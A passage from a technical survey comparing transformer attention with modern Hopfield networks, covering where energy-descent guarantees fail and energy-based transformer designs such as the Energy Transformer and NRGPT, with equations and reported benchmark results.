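The results so far describe a state that moves among fixed patterns and an output built from those same patterns. Dehghani calls the match with attention algebraically exact for this one update, but lists several features of transformers that fall outside it. Values differ from keys, a residual stream adds each output to the previous state, causal masking hides later tokens, and a finite stack of layers with different weights replaces repeated updates. Each feature removes an assumption from the proof that the energy falls. Some barely affect the proof, while others leave no energy function at all. For a few, researchers have measured how far trained models are from the proof's conditions.

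### Values that differ from keys

Ramsauer and colleagues derived the attention formula with values computed from the keys, $V = KW_V = YW_KW_V$, whereas a transformer computes $V = YW_V$ directly from the token vectors. In the original transformer's base model, those vectors have 512 entries and the keys have 64, so at least 448 independent directions in a token's vector have no effect on its key, though any of them can affect its value. Two tokens can therefore have identical keys but different values, which is impossible if $V = KW_V$.

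Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Hopfield Networks*, proposed a scheme that makes the difference easy to see. They wrote one-step retrieval as three operations:

$$z = P \cdot \operatorname{sep}\big(\operatorname{sim}(M, q)\big).$$

The similarity function compares the query $q$ with every stored vector in $M$. The separation function exaggerates the differences between the resulting scores. The memory then sums the output vectors in the projection matrix $P$, weighting each by its separated score. An autoassociative memory uses the same vectors in $M$ and $P$, and a heteroassociative memory uses different ones.

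| Memory | Similarity | Separation | Output vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield network, 1982 | dot product | none | the stored patterns |
| Sparse distributed memory | number of differing bits | threshold | a separate list |
| Dense associative memory | dot product | polynomial | the stored patterns |
| Modern Hopfield network | dot product | softmax | the stored patterns |
| Transformer attention | dot product | softmax | the values |

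Sparse distributed memory, as Pentti Kanerva described it in 1988, already kept addresses separate from contents. It selects all addresses within a fixed distance of the cue and adds up their contents. Attention, which keeps keys separate from values, can be classified as a heteroassociative memory that uses the modern Hopfield network's method of comparison.

Well-separated keys still give nearly exact retrieval when values replace patterns in the output, because the earlier limit on the weight given to the wrong patterns still applies. Millidge and colleagues predicted that autoassociative and heteroassociative memories would have the same capacity when the separation function is strong, because the first two operations determine which item is retrieved. Their experiments with both kinds of network confirmed this.

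Convergence is no longer guaranteed when the values differ from the keys. Take the three patterns of the earlier example, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$, as keys, and let the value of each be the next key in the list, wrapping around from the last to the first. At $\beta = 4$ the query $(0.8, 0.3)$ returns $(-0.12, 0.88)$. Using each output as the next query gives $(-0.89, 0.02)$, then $(0.94, 0.00)$, then $(-0.02, 0.98)$, and the state keeps cycling through the three patterns. No energy function can decrease at every step of this cycle, because its value would have to be lower each time the state returned to the same point. This behaviour is useful for recalling a sequence.

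Separate values also mean that an account of where stored patterns come from has to explain both how a token gets a key that suitable queries will match and how it gets a value worth returning. The experiments of Millidge and colleagues suggest that the matching is the harder part. They stored images, blanked out the top half of one and used the rest as the cue. With a sharp softmax ($\beta = 100$), comparing images by Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences between pixels) worked about as well as the dot product on handwritten digits, slightly better on the small photographs of CIFAR10 and much better on the more varied Tiny ImageNet. However, the dot product was more robust on Tiny ImageNet when the mask covered nearly the whole image. They concluded that once separation is strong enough, the similarity measure limits how well a memory handles damaged cues.

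Transformers keep the dot product but train the matrices that produce the vectors being compared. Later work on Hopfield networks has taken a similar approach. According to *Adaptive Hopfield Network* (2025), one extension adds a fourth operation, which maps the patterns into a space where they lie further apart before they are compared.

### Adding the output to the state

In the Hopfield update the old state drops out. In a transformer it stays, because each attention step adds its output to the residual stream. With the trained matrices left out for the moment, the update becomes

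$$\xi^{\text{new}} = \xi + Xp, \qquad p = \operatorname{softmax}(\beta X^\top \xi).$$

Since $Xp$ is the gradient of the log-sum-exp term, this is a gradient descent step of size one on $-\operatorname{lse}(\beta, X^\top\xi)$, without the quadratic term $\tfrac{1}{2}\xi^\top\xi$. This function still falls by at least $\lVert Xp \rVert^2$ at every step, because lse is convex and so lies above its tangents. However, it has no minimum, so nothing stops the state from growing.

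The residual connection makes the state grow, which makes retrieval more selective, as a larger $\beta$ would. At $\beta = 1$, repeated Hopfield updates took the query $(0.8, 0.3)$ to a blend of all three patterns that did not depend on the starting point. With the residual connection, the same query goes to $(1.24, 0.64)$, then $(1.80, 0.97)$, then $(2.47, 1.27)$. The weight on the pattern $(1,0)$ rises from 0.55 at the start to 0.76 after three updates, so the retrieved blend shifts towards the pattern that the query resembled most.

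Normalisation limits this growth. *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (Burger, Kabri and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified form of the normalisation used in models such as Llama. This simplified form divides each vector by its length, placing it on the unit sphere. On that sphere the missing term $\tfrac{1}{2}\xi^\top\xi$ is constant, so the Hopfield energy and $-\operatorname{lse}$ differ only by a constant.

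A short argument shows that the energy still falls. Let $\xi$ have length one, and let $u$ be the vector $\xi + Xp$ rescaled to length one. Of all unit vectors, $u$ has the largest dot product with $\xi + Xp$, so

$$(\xi + Xp)^\top u \;\ge\; (\xi + Xp)^\top \xi, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad (Xp)^\top (u - \xi) \;\ge\; 1 - \xi^\top u = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - \xi \rVert^2 .$$

By convexity, lse rises by at least the left-hand side of the second inequality, so the energy falls by at least half the squared distance moved, the same guarantee as for the plain update. The decrease also has a geometric explanation, since $\xi + Xp$ is twice $\tfrac{1}{2}\xi + \tfrac{1}{2}Xp$, the result of a half-length step on the Hopfield energy, and normalisation removes the factor of two.

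The trained matrices complicate this, because a head reads from the residual stream through $W_Q$ and $W_K$ but writes back to it through $W_V$ and an output matrix $W_O$. For a token with stream vector $r$ and a stored token $y_j$, the score is $r^\top D y_j$, where $D = W_QW_K^\top$ determines what the head matches. The gradient of the log-sum-exp term with respect to $r$ is then $\sum_j p_j D y_j$. The head adds $\sum_j p_j U y_j$ to the stream, where $U = (W_VW_O)^\top$ determines what it writes. If $U = D$ up to a positive factor, the update follows the gradient, and a residual attention step descends an energy over fixed keys. Ordinary training does not impose this condition, so the separate values are a more serious departure from the energy model than the residual connection.

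### Tokens that are both queries and memories

A Hopfield network's patterns stay fixed while its state changes. The same is true of cross-attention in the original transformer, where the tokens of a translation attend to the encoder's final representation of the source text. In self-attention, the queries and keys come from the same tokens. Each layer computes new keys from the vectors the previous layer updated, so each token's update changes the energy landscape for all the others. A step that lowers one token's energy on the old landscape may leave that token with higher energy on the new one.

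An energy for this situation has to cover all the tokens together. Geshkovski and colleagues developed one in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023), which treats tokens as particles that move on a sphere and influence one another. Depth in the network plays the part of time. In the notation of Burger and colleagues, who gave this picture a rigorous treatment, token $x_i$ moves according to

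$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \Pi_{x_i}\Big(\sum_j A_{ij} V x_j\Big), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z_i}\, e^{x_i^\top D x_j}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_k e^{x_i^\top D x_k}.$$

Here $V$ is a square matrix that acts on each token, and $\Pi_{x_i}$ removes the part of the motion that would take the token off the sphere. The proposed quantity is the interaction energy

$$\mathcal{E} = \sum_{i,j} e^{x_i^\top D x_j} = \sum_i Z_i .$$

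Each $Z_i$ is the sum inside the logarithm of a single token's Hopfield energy, so the interaction energy combines these sums across all tokens.

Burger and colleagues proved that $\mathcal{E}$ changes steadily in one direction if $D$ is symmetric and $V$ equals $D$ or $-D$. Every token appears in $\mathcal{E}$ twice, once on the left of $D$ and once on the right. If $D$ is symmetric, the two contributions to the rate of change are equal, which gives

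$$\frac{d\mathcal{E}}{dt} = 2\sum_i \Big(\sum_j e^{x_i^\top D x_j} D x_j\Big)^{\!\top} \frac{dx_i}{dt} .$$

If $V = D$, the vector in brackets is $Z_i$ times the velocity of token $i$ before the projection, so the right-hand side becomes $2\sum_i Z_i \lVert dx_i/dt \rVert^2$, which is never negative. If $V = -D$, the sign reverses. The interaction energy $\mathcal{E}$ therefore never decreases in the first case and never increases in the second, so both cases have an energy in the usual sense of a quantity that never increases, $-\mathcal{E}$ in the first and $\mathcal{E}$ in the second.

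If $D$ and $V$ are multiples of the identity, tokens attract one another. For two tokens separated by an angle $\theta$, with inverse temperature $\beta$, the equations reduce to

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{2\sin\theta}{1 + e^{\beta(1-\cos\theta)}} .$$

When the tokens are 60 degrees apart, the angle between them shrinks at about 37 degrees per unit of time for $\beta = 1$, but at only 0.7 degrees for $\beta = 10$. As the tokens approach each other, the denominator falls to 2 and the angle shrinks exponentially at the same rate for any $\beta$, so more selective attention delays the merger but does not prevent it.

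With many tokens the outcome is similar. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* proves that tokens cluster over long times at extreme temperatures, and draws on an earlier result that they cluster at any temperature when the vectors have at least three dimensions. When there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, the tokens approach a cluster exponentially fast. For a general symmetric $D$, Burger and colleagues found that if the eigenvalue of largest absolute value is positive, placing all tokens at one point along its eigenvector maximises the interaction energy. If the smallest eigenvalue is negative, the energy is also lowest with all tokens at a single point. They conjecture that if all eigenvalues are positive, the energy is lowest when the tokens spread over the whole sphere.

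A single cluster is a poor memory because all the keys are identical, so every query retrieves the same thing. Something similar occurs in trained networks. Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, trained a medium-sized GPT-2 language model and measured the cosine similarity between token vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The most common value was 1 in both the middle and the last of the model's 24 layers, so some tokens had become indistinguishable in direction despite the residual connections and feed-forward steps. This result is suggestive, but it can't confirm the theory, because the theorems assume that, unlike in GPT-2, every layer has the same weights and every token can attend to every other.

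Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2026) point out in *YuriiFormer* that a learned value matrix can pull tokens together, push them apart or do some of each, and that it can differ from layer to layer. They therefore don't claim that a transformer consistently minimises or maximises one fixed energy. They still describe an attention layer as a gradient step on the interaction energy, altered by the layer's own matrices, and the feed-forward step as a gradient step on a second energy that acts on each token separately. They used this analogy as a source of designs. Adding momentum, a standard way to speed up gradient descent, lowered the prediction error of small language models on two datasets. That supports the analogy as a guide to design, but a network can benefit from momentum without descending any particular function.

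### Scores that differ in the two directions

The interaction energy needs $D$ to be symmetric, which means that token $i$ scores token $j$ exactly as $j$ scores $i$. The general gradient shows why:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{E}}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \Big( e^{x_i^\top D x_j} D x_j + e^{x_j^\top D x_i} D^\top x_j \Big).$$

The first term comes from token $i$'s own query, and the second from the queries that other tokens direct at it. Attention computes only the first. When $D$ is symmetric, the two terms are equal, so the first determines the whole gradient. Otherwise they can point in different directions, and the token's motion need not follow the gradient.

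Asymmetry is useful for modelling language. A pronoun is easier to interpret if the model finds the name it refers to, but finding the pronoun helps less in interpreting the name. Separate query and key matrices allow such one-way relations. If the two matrices were equal, $D$ would be $W_QW_Q^\top$, which is always symmetric.

Causal masking removes the second term, whatever the matrices are, because influence between tokens runs only from earlier ones to later ones. Burger and colleagues name masked attention as an important case that their energy does not cover. They expect the symmetric part of the interaction to determine the long-run behaviour in the general case, but leave the proof to future work.

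For a single new token, masking brings a transformer closer to a Hopfield network. When a language model generates text, the keys and values of all earlier tokens are already in the cache, so within each layer the new token attends to a fixed list, apart from the one entry it contributes itself. The condition for that token to descend an energy is then the one for fixed keys, $U = D$, which does not require $D$ to be symmetric. Masking therefore destroys the joint energy of all the tokens, but each token could still have a separate energy at each layer.

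Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, measured how symmetric $W_QW_K^\top$ is in trained models. Any square matrix $M$ splits into a symmetric part, $M_s = \tfrac{1}{2}(M + M^\top)$, and a skew-symmetric part, $M_n = \tfrac{1}{2}(M - M^\top)$. Their score is proportional to

$$\frac{\lVert M_s\rVert^2 - \lVert M_n\rVert^2}{\lVert M\rVert^2},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. It is positive if the symmetric part is larger, negative if the skew-symmetric part is larger, and close to zero for a random matrix.

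They compared encoder-only models such as BERT and ModernBERT, in which every token can attend to every other, with decoder-only models such as GPT, LLaMA 3, Phi and Mistral, which apply causal masking. Encoders had higher symmetry scores than decoders in every family they examined, and the same difference appeared in vision and audio models. In decoders, a few columns of the matrix were much larger than the rest. Each column multiplies one coordinate of the vector of the token being scored, so a few of that token's coordinates have an outsized effect on how much other tokens attend to it.

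The training objective explains the difference. Saponati and colleagues showed that when token $j$ helps to predict token $i$, training changes the matrix by a multiple of $x_i x_j^\top$, the outer product of their vectors. Encoders learn by filling in missing words, so each token in a pair serves as context for the other. The pair therefore contributes both $x_i x_j^\top$ and its transpose $x_j x_i^\top$ in similar amounts, and their sum is nearly symmetric. Decoders learn by predicting the next token, so only the earlier token serves as context for the later one, and the pair contributes only one of the two products.

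In 12-layer models trained for the study, the scores started at zero and then moved apart. The late layers of the encoders became the most symmetric, while the decoders stayed almost without symmetry and had strongly skew-symmetric matrices in the middle layers. Four-layer encoders that started with symmetric matrices reached the final loss of ordinary ones with 26% to 73% less training, depending on the dataset. Twelve-layer encoders needed 20% less training on one dataset, 35% less on another, and no less on a third. The initially symmetric matrices lost some of their symmetry during training but ended up more symmetric than those that started at random.

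This extends an older finding about image models. According to Saponati and colleagues, Trockman and Kolter noticed in 2023 that the query-key matrix of trained transformers often has a pronounced diagonal. Initialising the matrix close to the identity improved accuracy in image classification. The identity is the simplest symmetric matrix, and it makes the score between two tokens the dot product of their vectors. A head with such weights therefore compares tokens almost as a Hopfield network compares a state with its patterns.

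The symmetry measurements score each layer as a whole. The product of a layer's full query and key matrices is the sum of the products for its heads, so asymmetric heads can add up to a symmetric layer. The measurements also leave out the value matrices, although a joint energy requires the values to match as well as symmetry. Even so, they show that the encoders in which Ramsauer and colleagues studied attention are closer to the energy model than the masked decoders used for text generation.

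### One pass through many landscapes

A Hopfield network applies the same weights repeatedly until its state stops changing, whereas a transformer applies each layer once, and each layer has different matrices. Even if every layer satisfied the conditions for an energy, the update in the first layer would lower that layer's energy, $E_1$, while the update in the second would lower a different energy, $E_2$, and could raise $E_1$ again. No single energy would therefore necessarily decrease through the whole network.

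Stopping after one update matters less, because one update is enough when the keys are well separated. The change of weights is the larger departure, because a prompt then produces a separate set of stored patterns in every head of every layer.

Ramsauer and colleagues found that some heads in BERT spread their attention over most of the input and others over a few tokens. They also followed a smaller BERT through training. Heads in its middle layers often narrowed to a few tokens after 9,000 to 10,000 steps, around the time of the second large drop in the loss, and then changed little for the rest of the 1.45 million steps. Ramsauer and colleagues raised the possibility that the narrowing was an artefact, perhaps even a harmful one.

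"Hopfield Networks is All You Need" proposes that heads which average over most of the input could take their weights from a bell curve over positions, with a learned centre and width. In BERT's base model, this would take 1,024 parameters per head instead of 98,304. Such a head would not be an associative memory, because its weights would not depend on the query. These results date from 2020 and come from encoders with short inputs, so they are no direct evidence about the decoders behind current language models, where masking and much longer contexts could lead to different results.

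Treating depth as time also exposes an assumption in the link between Hopfield networks and attention. The derivation from two layers of neurons needed the pattern neurons to react much faster than the state, which physicists call the adiabatic limit. Millidge and colleagues made the same assumption when they derived their general energy. Masumura and Taki dropped it. If the pattern neurons react at a finite speed, they keep a trace of earlier scores, and the discrete equations become

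$$h_n = \alpha' h_{n-1} + (1-\alpha')\, q_n K_n^\top, \qquad x_{n+1} = \alpha x_n + (1-\alpha)\operatorname{softmax}(h_n)\, V_n .$$

Here $n$ is the layer number and $h_n$, the hidden state, is a running average of the attention scores. With $\alpha' = 0.5$, the current layer's scores have a weight of one half, the previous layer's scores have a weight of one quarter, and so on. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the weight of the residual connection and comes from the length of the time step. Setting $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ to zero gives ordinary attention without a residual connection. The change adds no trained parameters, and it adds little computation because the scores are already computed.

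Masumura and Taki trained models from scratch with and without the hidden state, mostly with both parameters set to 0.5. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the image models and perplexity for the language models. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Model and dataset | Ordinary attention | With hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, WikiText-103 | 22.87 | 20.70 |
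| GPT-2 medium, WikiText-103 | 20.85 | 19.61 |
| LLaMA architecture, WikiText-103 | 14.49 | 14.29 |
| Vision transformer, tiny, CIFAR-100 | 73.08 | 72.03 |
| Vision transformer, large, CIFAR-100 | 72.91 | 75.78 |
| Vision transformer, base, ImageNet | 76.07 | 76.43 |

Both GPT-2 models improved clearly, but the LLaMA architecture, which has a more refined design, gained only about 1%, and the smallest image model got worse. A simple classifier was then trained on the features of the ImageNet model, this time with $\alpha = 0.7$. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 87.5% on photographs of cars and from 81.2% to 93.9% on flowers, but fell from 95.0% to 83.6% on dogs.

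They attribute the gains to less clustering of tokens. Dong and colleagues had shown earlier that in a network made only of attention layers, without residual connections, an upper bound on the differences between tokens is roughly cubed at every layer. A bound of 0.1 would become 0.001 after one layer and a billionth after two. With the hidden state, the bound shrinks by only a constant factor per layer. A looser upper bound does not prove that the tokens stay different, but the experiments also suggest that they cluster less. In the GPT-2 model with hidden states, the peak at a cosine similarity of 1 disappeared. In image models without residual connections, four layers reached 64% on CIFAR-100 with the hidden state and 32% without it. At twelve layers both versions fell to chance level, so the hidden state slows the collapse but does not stop it.

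These gains do not depend on a proof that an energy decreases. Masumura and Taki used one matrix to compute the scores and an unrelated one to compute the output, as a transformer does. They note that this breaks the symmetry that Krotov and Hopfield's proof relies on, and that interpreting the energy in the asymmetric case is an open problem.

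## Transformers rebuilt to minimise an explicit energy

A designer can also choose the energy first and use its gradient as the layer. The tokens then move toward lower energy by construction, but the energy also determines the values, which a transformer normally learns separately. *Energy Transformer* (Hoover, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes such a network for tokens that all influence one another. Later designs adapt the idea to language models, in which tokens influence only later ones.

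### One energy for all the tokens

The Energy Transformer applies a single block repeatedly to the same tokens instead of passing them through a stack of different layers. Its energy depends on the tokens after layer normalisation, $g_1, \dots, g_N$, and has two terms. For one head, the attention term is

$$E^{\text{att}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log \sum_{j \neq i} e^{\beta\, g_i^\top D g_j}, \qquad D = W_QW_K^\top .$$

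Each token contributes the log-sum-exp term of a modern Hopfield energy, with that token as the state and all the others as the stored patterns. If there are several heads, their energies add up. The feed-forward term is

$$E^{\text{ff}} = -\sum_i \sum_\mu G(\xi^\mu \cdot g_i),$$

where the vectors $\xi^\mu$ are trained weights and the function $G$ sets the steepness. This is the energy of a dense associative memory, applied to each token separately. Its gradient is an ordinary feed-forward step whose second matrix is the transpose of the first.

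The attention term is an in-context memory that stores the other tokens, which change while the block runs. The feed-forward term is a parametric memory. The network lowers the sum of the two energies.

Each token follows the Lagrangian rule, $\tau\, dx_i/dt = -\partial E/\partial g_i$. Since layer normalisation has a convex Lagrangian, the energy cannot rise if the time steps are small enough. Normalisation also keeps the vectors $g_i$ bounded, so the energy has a lower bound.

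### The gradient in two parts

Let $a_{ij}$ be the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to token $j$. The attention term pushes token $i$ in the direction

$$-\frac{\partial E^{\text{att}}}{\partial g_i} = \sum_{j \neq i} a_{ij}\, D g_j \;+\; \sum_{j \neq i} a_{ji}\, D^\top g_j .$$

As in the gradient of the interaction energy, the first sum comes from token $i$'s role as a query and the second from its role as a key. The first sum is ordinary attention in which the value of token $j$ is $Dg_j$, which is $W_Q$ times the key of token $j$. The query and key matrices determine this value, so the network has no value matrix to train.

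The second sum, which ordinary attention leaves out, moves token $i$ so that its key better matches the queries of the tokens that attend to it. The shares in the first sum add up to one, but those in the second can total anything between 0 and $N-1$, so the second sum has little effect on a token unless others attend to it, and a strong effect when many do.

Moving a token changes a key that the other tokens use, and so changes their energies. Hoover and colleagues need the second sum to account for this effect.

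With only two tokens, this can cancel a one-way relation completely. Suppose that $D$ rotates vectors by 90 degrees and that $g_2 = (1, 0)$. Each token can attend only to the other, so both shares are 1. The first sum pushes token 1 towards $Dg_2 = (0, 1)$, and the second pushes it equally hard towards $D^\top g_2 = (0, -1)$. Neither token moves, because the energy is zero wherever the tokens are. Ordinary attention with the same matrix and the matching values would move both. With three or more tokens, the shares usually differ in the two directions, so the cancellation is only partial.

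Tying the values to the keys also limits what a head can return. In the Energy Transformer, the first sum returns a function of the key alone, so two tokens with the same key make the same contribution. A head can still retrieve the name that goes with a face, but only by completing a pattern that contains both. Tying also makes it simpler to explain where stored patterns come from, because explaining the keys also explains the values.

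### Images and graphs

Hoover and colleagues trained the network to complete photographs from ImageNet. They cut each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and replaced half of them with a placeholder that carried only the patch's position. The block then ran for 12 steps before a linear decoder turned the tokens back into pixels. The reconstructions had plausible textures and object boundaries, but the network had trouble with global structure. For example, it failed to restore both eyes of a white dog.

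Since every step moves the tokens within the same space, the decoder can also display each energy term's contribution as an image. In the early steps, almost all the useful signal for the missing patches came from attention. Later the attention signal blurred, and the feed-forward term sharpened the result. The network thus took rough content from the other tokens and refined it with patterns from its weights. The decoder can also display the feed-forward memories as small image patches, which is not generally possible for the weights of an ordinary transformer.

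The numerical tests used graphs, with one token for each node. The first task was to find fraudulent reviews, users or accounts in four datasets, with either 1% or 40% of the nodes used for training. The Energy Transformer beat a graph transformer in every case, although networks specialised for the task were often close. The gap between the two transformers was largest in a social network with 40% of the nodes used for training, where the Energy Transformer had a macro-F1 score of 83.5 and the graph transformer 68.2. The best specialised network scored 83.9. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each class, then averages the results over the two classes.

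On a second task, classifying whole graphs (mostly molecules and proteins), the network had the highest accuracy on seven of eight datasets. Some margins were very large, such as 99.8% against 78.4% on a dataset of enzymes. However, the other models' scores came from earlier papers, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. For this task, the network used several blocks in sequence, so the energy guarantee applied only within each block.

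### A separate energy for each token of a text

This energy cannot be used for ordinary language models, because when a later token attends to an earlier one, the second sum in the gradient changes the earlier token according to the later token's query. During training, this would give the model access to the words it has to predict. During generation, it would alter keys that are already cached. A causal mask stops later tokens from changing earlier ones, but it also removes the guarantee that the total energy falls.

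Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *NRGPT*, gave every token its own energy instead:

$$E_i = -\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_h \alpha_h \log \sum_{j < i} e^{\beta\, g_i^\top D_h g_j} + E^{\text{ff}}(g_i), \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i - \eta\, \frac{\partial E_i}{\partial g_i}.$$

Here $h$ indexes the heads, $\alpha_h$ is a learned weight for each head, and $\eta$ is a matrix called the inference rate. Each token follows the gradient of its own energy with respect to its own state, so the second sum disappears. As in the Energy Transformer, one block runs repeatedly, but now each token must become a prediction of the next token.

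All the tokens move at the same time, so a token's energy can rise while the tokens before it are still moving. The first token depends on no other, so its energy only falls and it eventually settles. The second token then has a fixed context, so its energy also falls until it settles, and the same argument applies to each later token. The proof requires $\eta$ to be a positive multiple of the scaling factors in the normalisation step. Without normalisation, the symmetric part of $\eta$ only needs to have no negative eigenvalues.

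The inference rate $\eta$ also affects the values. Each head adds a weighted sum of the vectors $\alpha_h\, \eta D_h g_j$ to the state, so these vectors act as values. If $\eta$ can be any learned matrix, a head can match one feature and write another, although all heads must share the same $\eta$. This restores some of the freedom of an ordinary value matrix but removes the guarantee.

The first test used nested arithmetic on short lists of whole numbers. A recurrent GPT, an ordinary transformer that also reuses one block, passed 80% accuracy with about 23,000 parameters. Two versions of NRGPT needed about 24,000 and 30,000 to do the same. When Dehmamy and colleagues fixed $\eta$ so that the guarantee applied, every token had less energy after 30 steps than at the start. A 100-step model with an unconstrained $\eta$ also settled in practice and solved every problem.

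The comparison on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, is more informative about language. The table gives the validation loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. At "equal width", all three models use token vectors of 768 numbers.

| Model | Parameters at equal width | Loss | Parameters at similar size | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT with 12 different layers | 124M | 2.92 | 124M | 2.93 |
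| Recurrent GPT | 85M | 3.45 | 126M | 3.08 |
| NRGPT | 90M | 3.47 | 128M | 3.30 |

At equal width, almost all of the gap in loss between GPT and NRGPT comes from reusing one block. At similar size, reuse raises the loss by 0.15 and the energy form raises it by a further 0.22. Perplexity is 18.7 for GPT, 21.8 for the recurrent GPT and 27.1 for NRGPT. NRGPT was also more sensitive to its training settings, and one step of its block took up to twice the computation of a recurrent GPT step with the same number of parameters.

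On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 128-million-parameter NRGPT scored 29.3%, against 28.0% for GPT and 26.0% for the recurrent model. Guessing gives 25%, so these differences are weak evidence, as Dehmamy and colleagues acknowledge.

Dotlačil and Takmaz (2026), in *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty*, tested whether NRGPT's energy could predict how long people take to read each word. They used a model with the same settings as the 128-million-parameter one, which runs its block six times. In three sets of reading times, adding the energy improved predictions that already used two standard measures, the word's improbability and the spread of the model's attention.

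They also compared phrases such as "the firemen that the residents called" with the easier "the firemen that called the residents". Readers are slower at "called" in the first phrase, and the energy there was clearly higher after the fifth step, but the difference had disappeared after the sixth and last step. The model's $\eta$ was a learned matrix, so individual steps did not have to lower the energy, though most did. The study therefore supports the view that the energy usefully describes the model's processing, but it does not test the guarantee.

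Energy-Based Transformers, which Gladstone and colleagues introduced in 2025, are a different kind of model despite the similar name. According to Dehmamy and colleagues, the network is a standard transformer that outputs an energy for a candidate prediction. The model improves the candidate by adjusting it to lower its energy. In NRGPT, by contrast, the gradient of the energy is itself the transformer block. The attention layers in an Energy-Based Transformer still use separate values, so the output energy does not constrain what each head stores or returns.

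### Tied weights in standard layers

NRGPT combines two restrictions, since it ties the values to the keys and also uses the same weights at every depth. Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, kept different weights in each layer, which makes the effect of tying easier to see. In their design, the vectors $h_1, \dots, h_i$ that enter a layer stay fixed, and a new variable $x$ starts at $h_i$. The attention layer is one gradient step on

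$$\epsilon(x) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k \log \sum_{j \le i} e^{\beta\, x^\top D_k h_j},$$

where $k$ numbers the heads. The step adds $\sum_k \sum_j a^k_{ij} D_k h_j$ to $h_i$, where $a^k_{ij}$ is the attention share in head $k$. This is standard attention if the value matrix equals the key matrix and the output matrix is the transpose of the query matrix. Two matrices then replace four, which halves the number of parameters.

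The same method works for gated feed-forward layers, which current models often use. Such a layer makes two projections of a token, passes one through a nonlinear function, multiplies the two together, and projects the product back down. A suitable energy makes the down-projection matrix the transpose of one of the other two matrices, which saves a third of the parameters. The tied attention layer meets the earlier condition for fixed keys, so its step always lowers the layer's energy, but the feed-forward step is not guaranteed to lower the feed-forward layer's energy.

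Xu and colleagues compared these layers with those of a Llama-style transformer in models of 86 to 162 million parameters. Tied attention raised perplexity only slightly, despite having half the parameters. Tied feed-forward layers raised it more, but widening them to the original number of parameters gave a modest improvement over the baseline while requiring more computation. All of the models used the learning rate that suited the baseline. A later sweep suggested that the tied models may work better with a higher one, so the comparison may overstate how much tying raises perplexity.

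Good performance required adding a diagonal matrix to $D_k$, which otherwise has a low rank because keys are much shorter than token vectors. With this addition, the returned vector $D_k h_j$ contains a scaled copy of every coordinate of the token, not only those that the short key can represent. This probably eases the restriction that tying places on values, but it also changes how the head compares tokens.

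Two updates per layer worked better than one and could make tied attention beat the baseline with fewer parameters. The keys stayed fixed during both updates, so the layer queried the same memory twice, as a Hopfield network does. Applying an ordinary attention layer twice gave no benefit and sometimes made the model worse. Three or more updates brought no consistent gain, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training through many repetitions.

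Models built entirely from these layers trained stably and came close to the Llama baselines with fewer parameters. The largest, with about 256 million parameters, outperformed its baseline but had two more layers. Llama encodes word order with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys. These are difficult to use with the energy form because, when a key is also a value, the rotation makes the value depend on the query's position as well, which takes much more memory. Xu and colleagues instead added a penalty to each score that grows with the distance between the tokens.

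### Replacing plain gradient descent

If an attention layer is a gradient step, a better optimiser might give a better layer. *Attention as Intrinsic Optimizer* (Ren, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) divides the design of attention into the energy of one pair of tokens, the rule for combining these energies, and the method for minimising the result. Summing squared dot products gives the energy of Hopfield's 1982 network and leads to linear attention, which has no softmax. Combining plain dot products through a log-sum-exp function leads to standard attention.

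They then varied the method. Writing $f(z)$ for the attention output at state $z$, they replaced $z \leftarrow z + f(z)$ with a momentum update,

$$p \leftarrow \mu p + f(z), \qquad z \leftarrow z + \eta p .$$

The vector $p$ is a decaying sum of earlier layers' outputs. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\eta = 1$, a layer's output moves the state by its full amount at that layer, by half as much at the next and by a quarter at the one after. Nesterov's version computes the attention output at a predicted position further along the direction of $p$. In the experiments, a small network computed $\mu$ from the input.

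A third variant approximates Newton's method, which scales each step according to the curvature of the energy, here the covariance of the retrieved patterns. The variant therefore shrinks the coordinates of a head's output where the attended values differ most.

In the momentum models of Zimin and colleagues, the attention and feed-forward steps both update a separate velocity vector for each token. The table gives validation perplexity for the two studies, converted from the loss for the OpenWebText models. MiniPile is a small subset of a large, mixed text collection.

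| Dataset and model size | Ordinary | Momentum | Nesterov |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniPile, 160M | 12.92 | 12.82 | 12.82 |
| MiniPile, 300M | 11.48 | 11.31 | 11.29 |
| OpenWebText, 124M | 19.89 | 18.63 | 18.54 |
| OpenWebText, 354M | 15.77 | 14.95 | 14.91 |

In the first study, the Nesterov model with 300 million parameters reached the baseline's loss with about 14% less computation. Results on other tests were mixed. Momentum raised accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 24.5% to 26.7%, but both momentum variants scored slightly lower than the baseline on easy science questions. The Newton variant reduced the loss only slightly.

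The larger gains on OpenWebText need a correction for model size, because the momentum models learn an extra table of starting velocities. This table, which the nominal sizes do not include, adds 38.6 million parameters to the smaller model and 51.5 million to the larger. Looking up a velocity takes very little computation, but the extra parameters may account for part of the improvement. The Nesterov models also did better on a test of choosing plausible continuations, scoring 31.8% against 30.0% at the smaller size and 36.8% against 35.5% at the larger.

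Both studies kept separate, trainable value matrices, so none of these networks is guaranteed to lower an energy. Momentum can also raise the energy on some steps even when the gradient is exact.

### What the guarantee is worth

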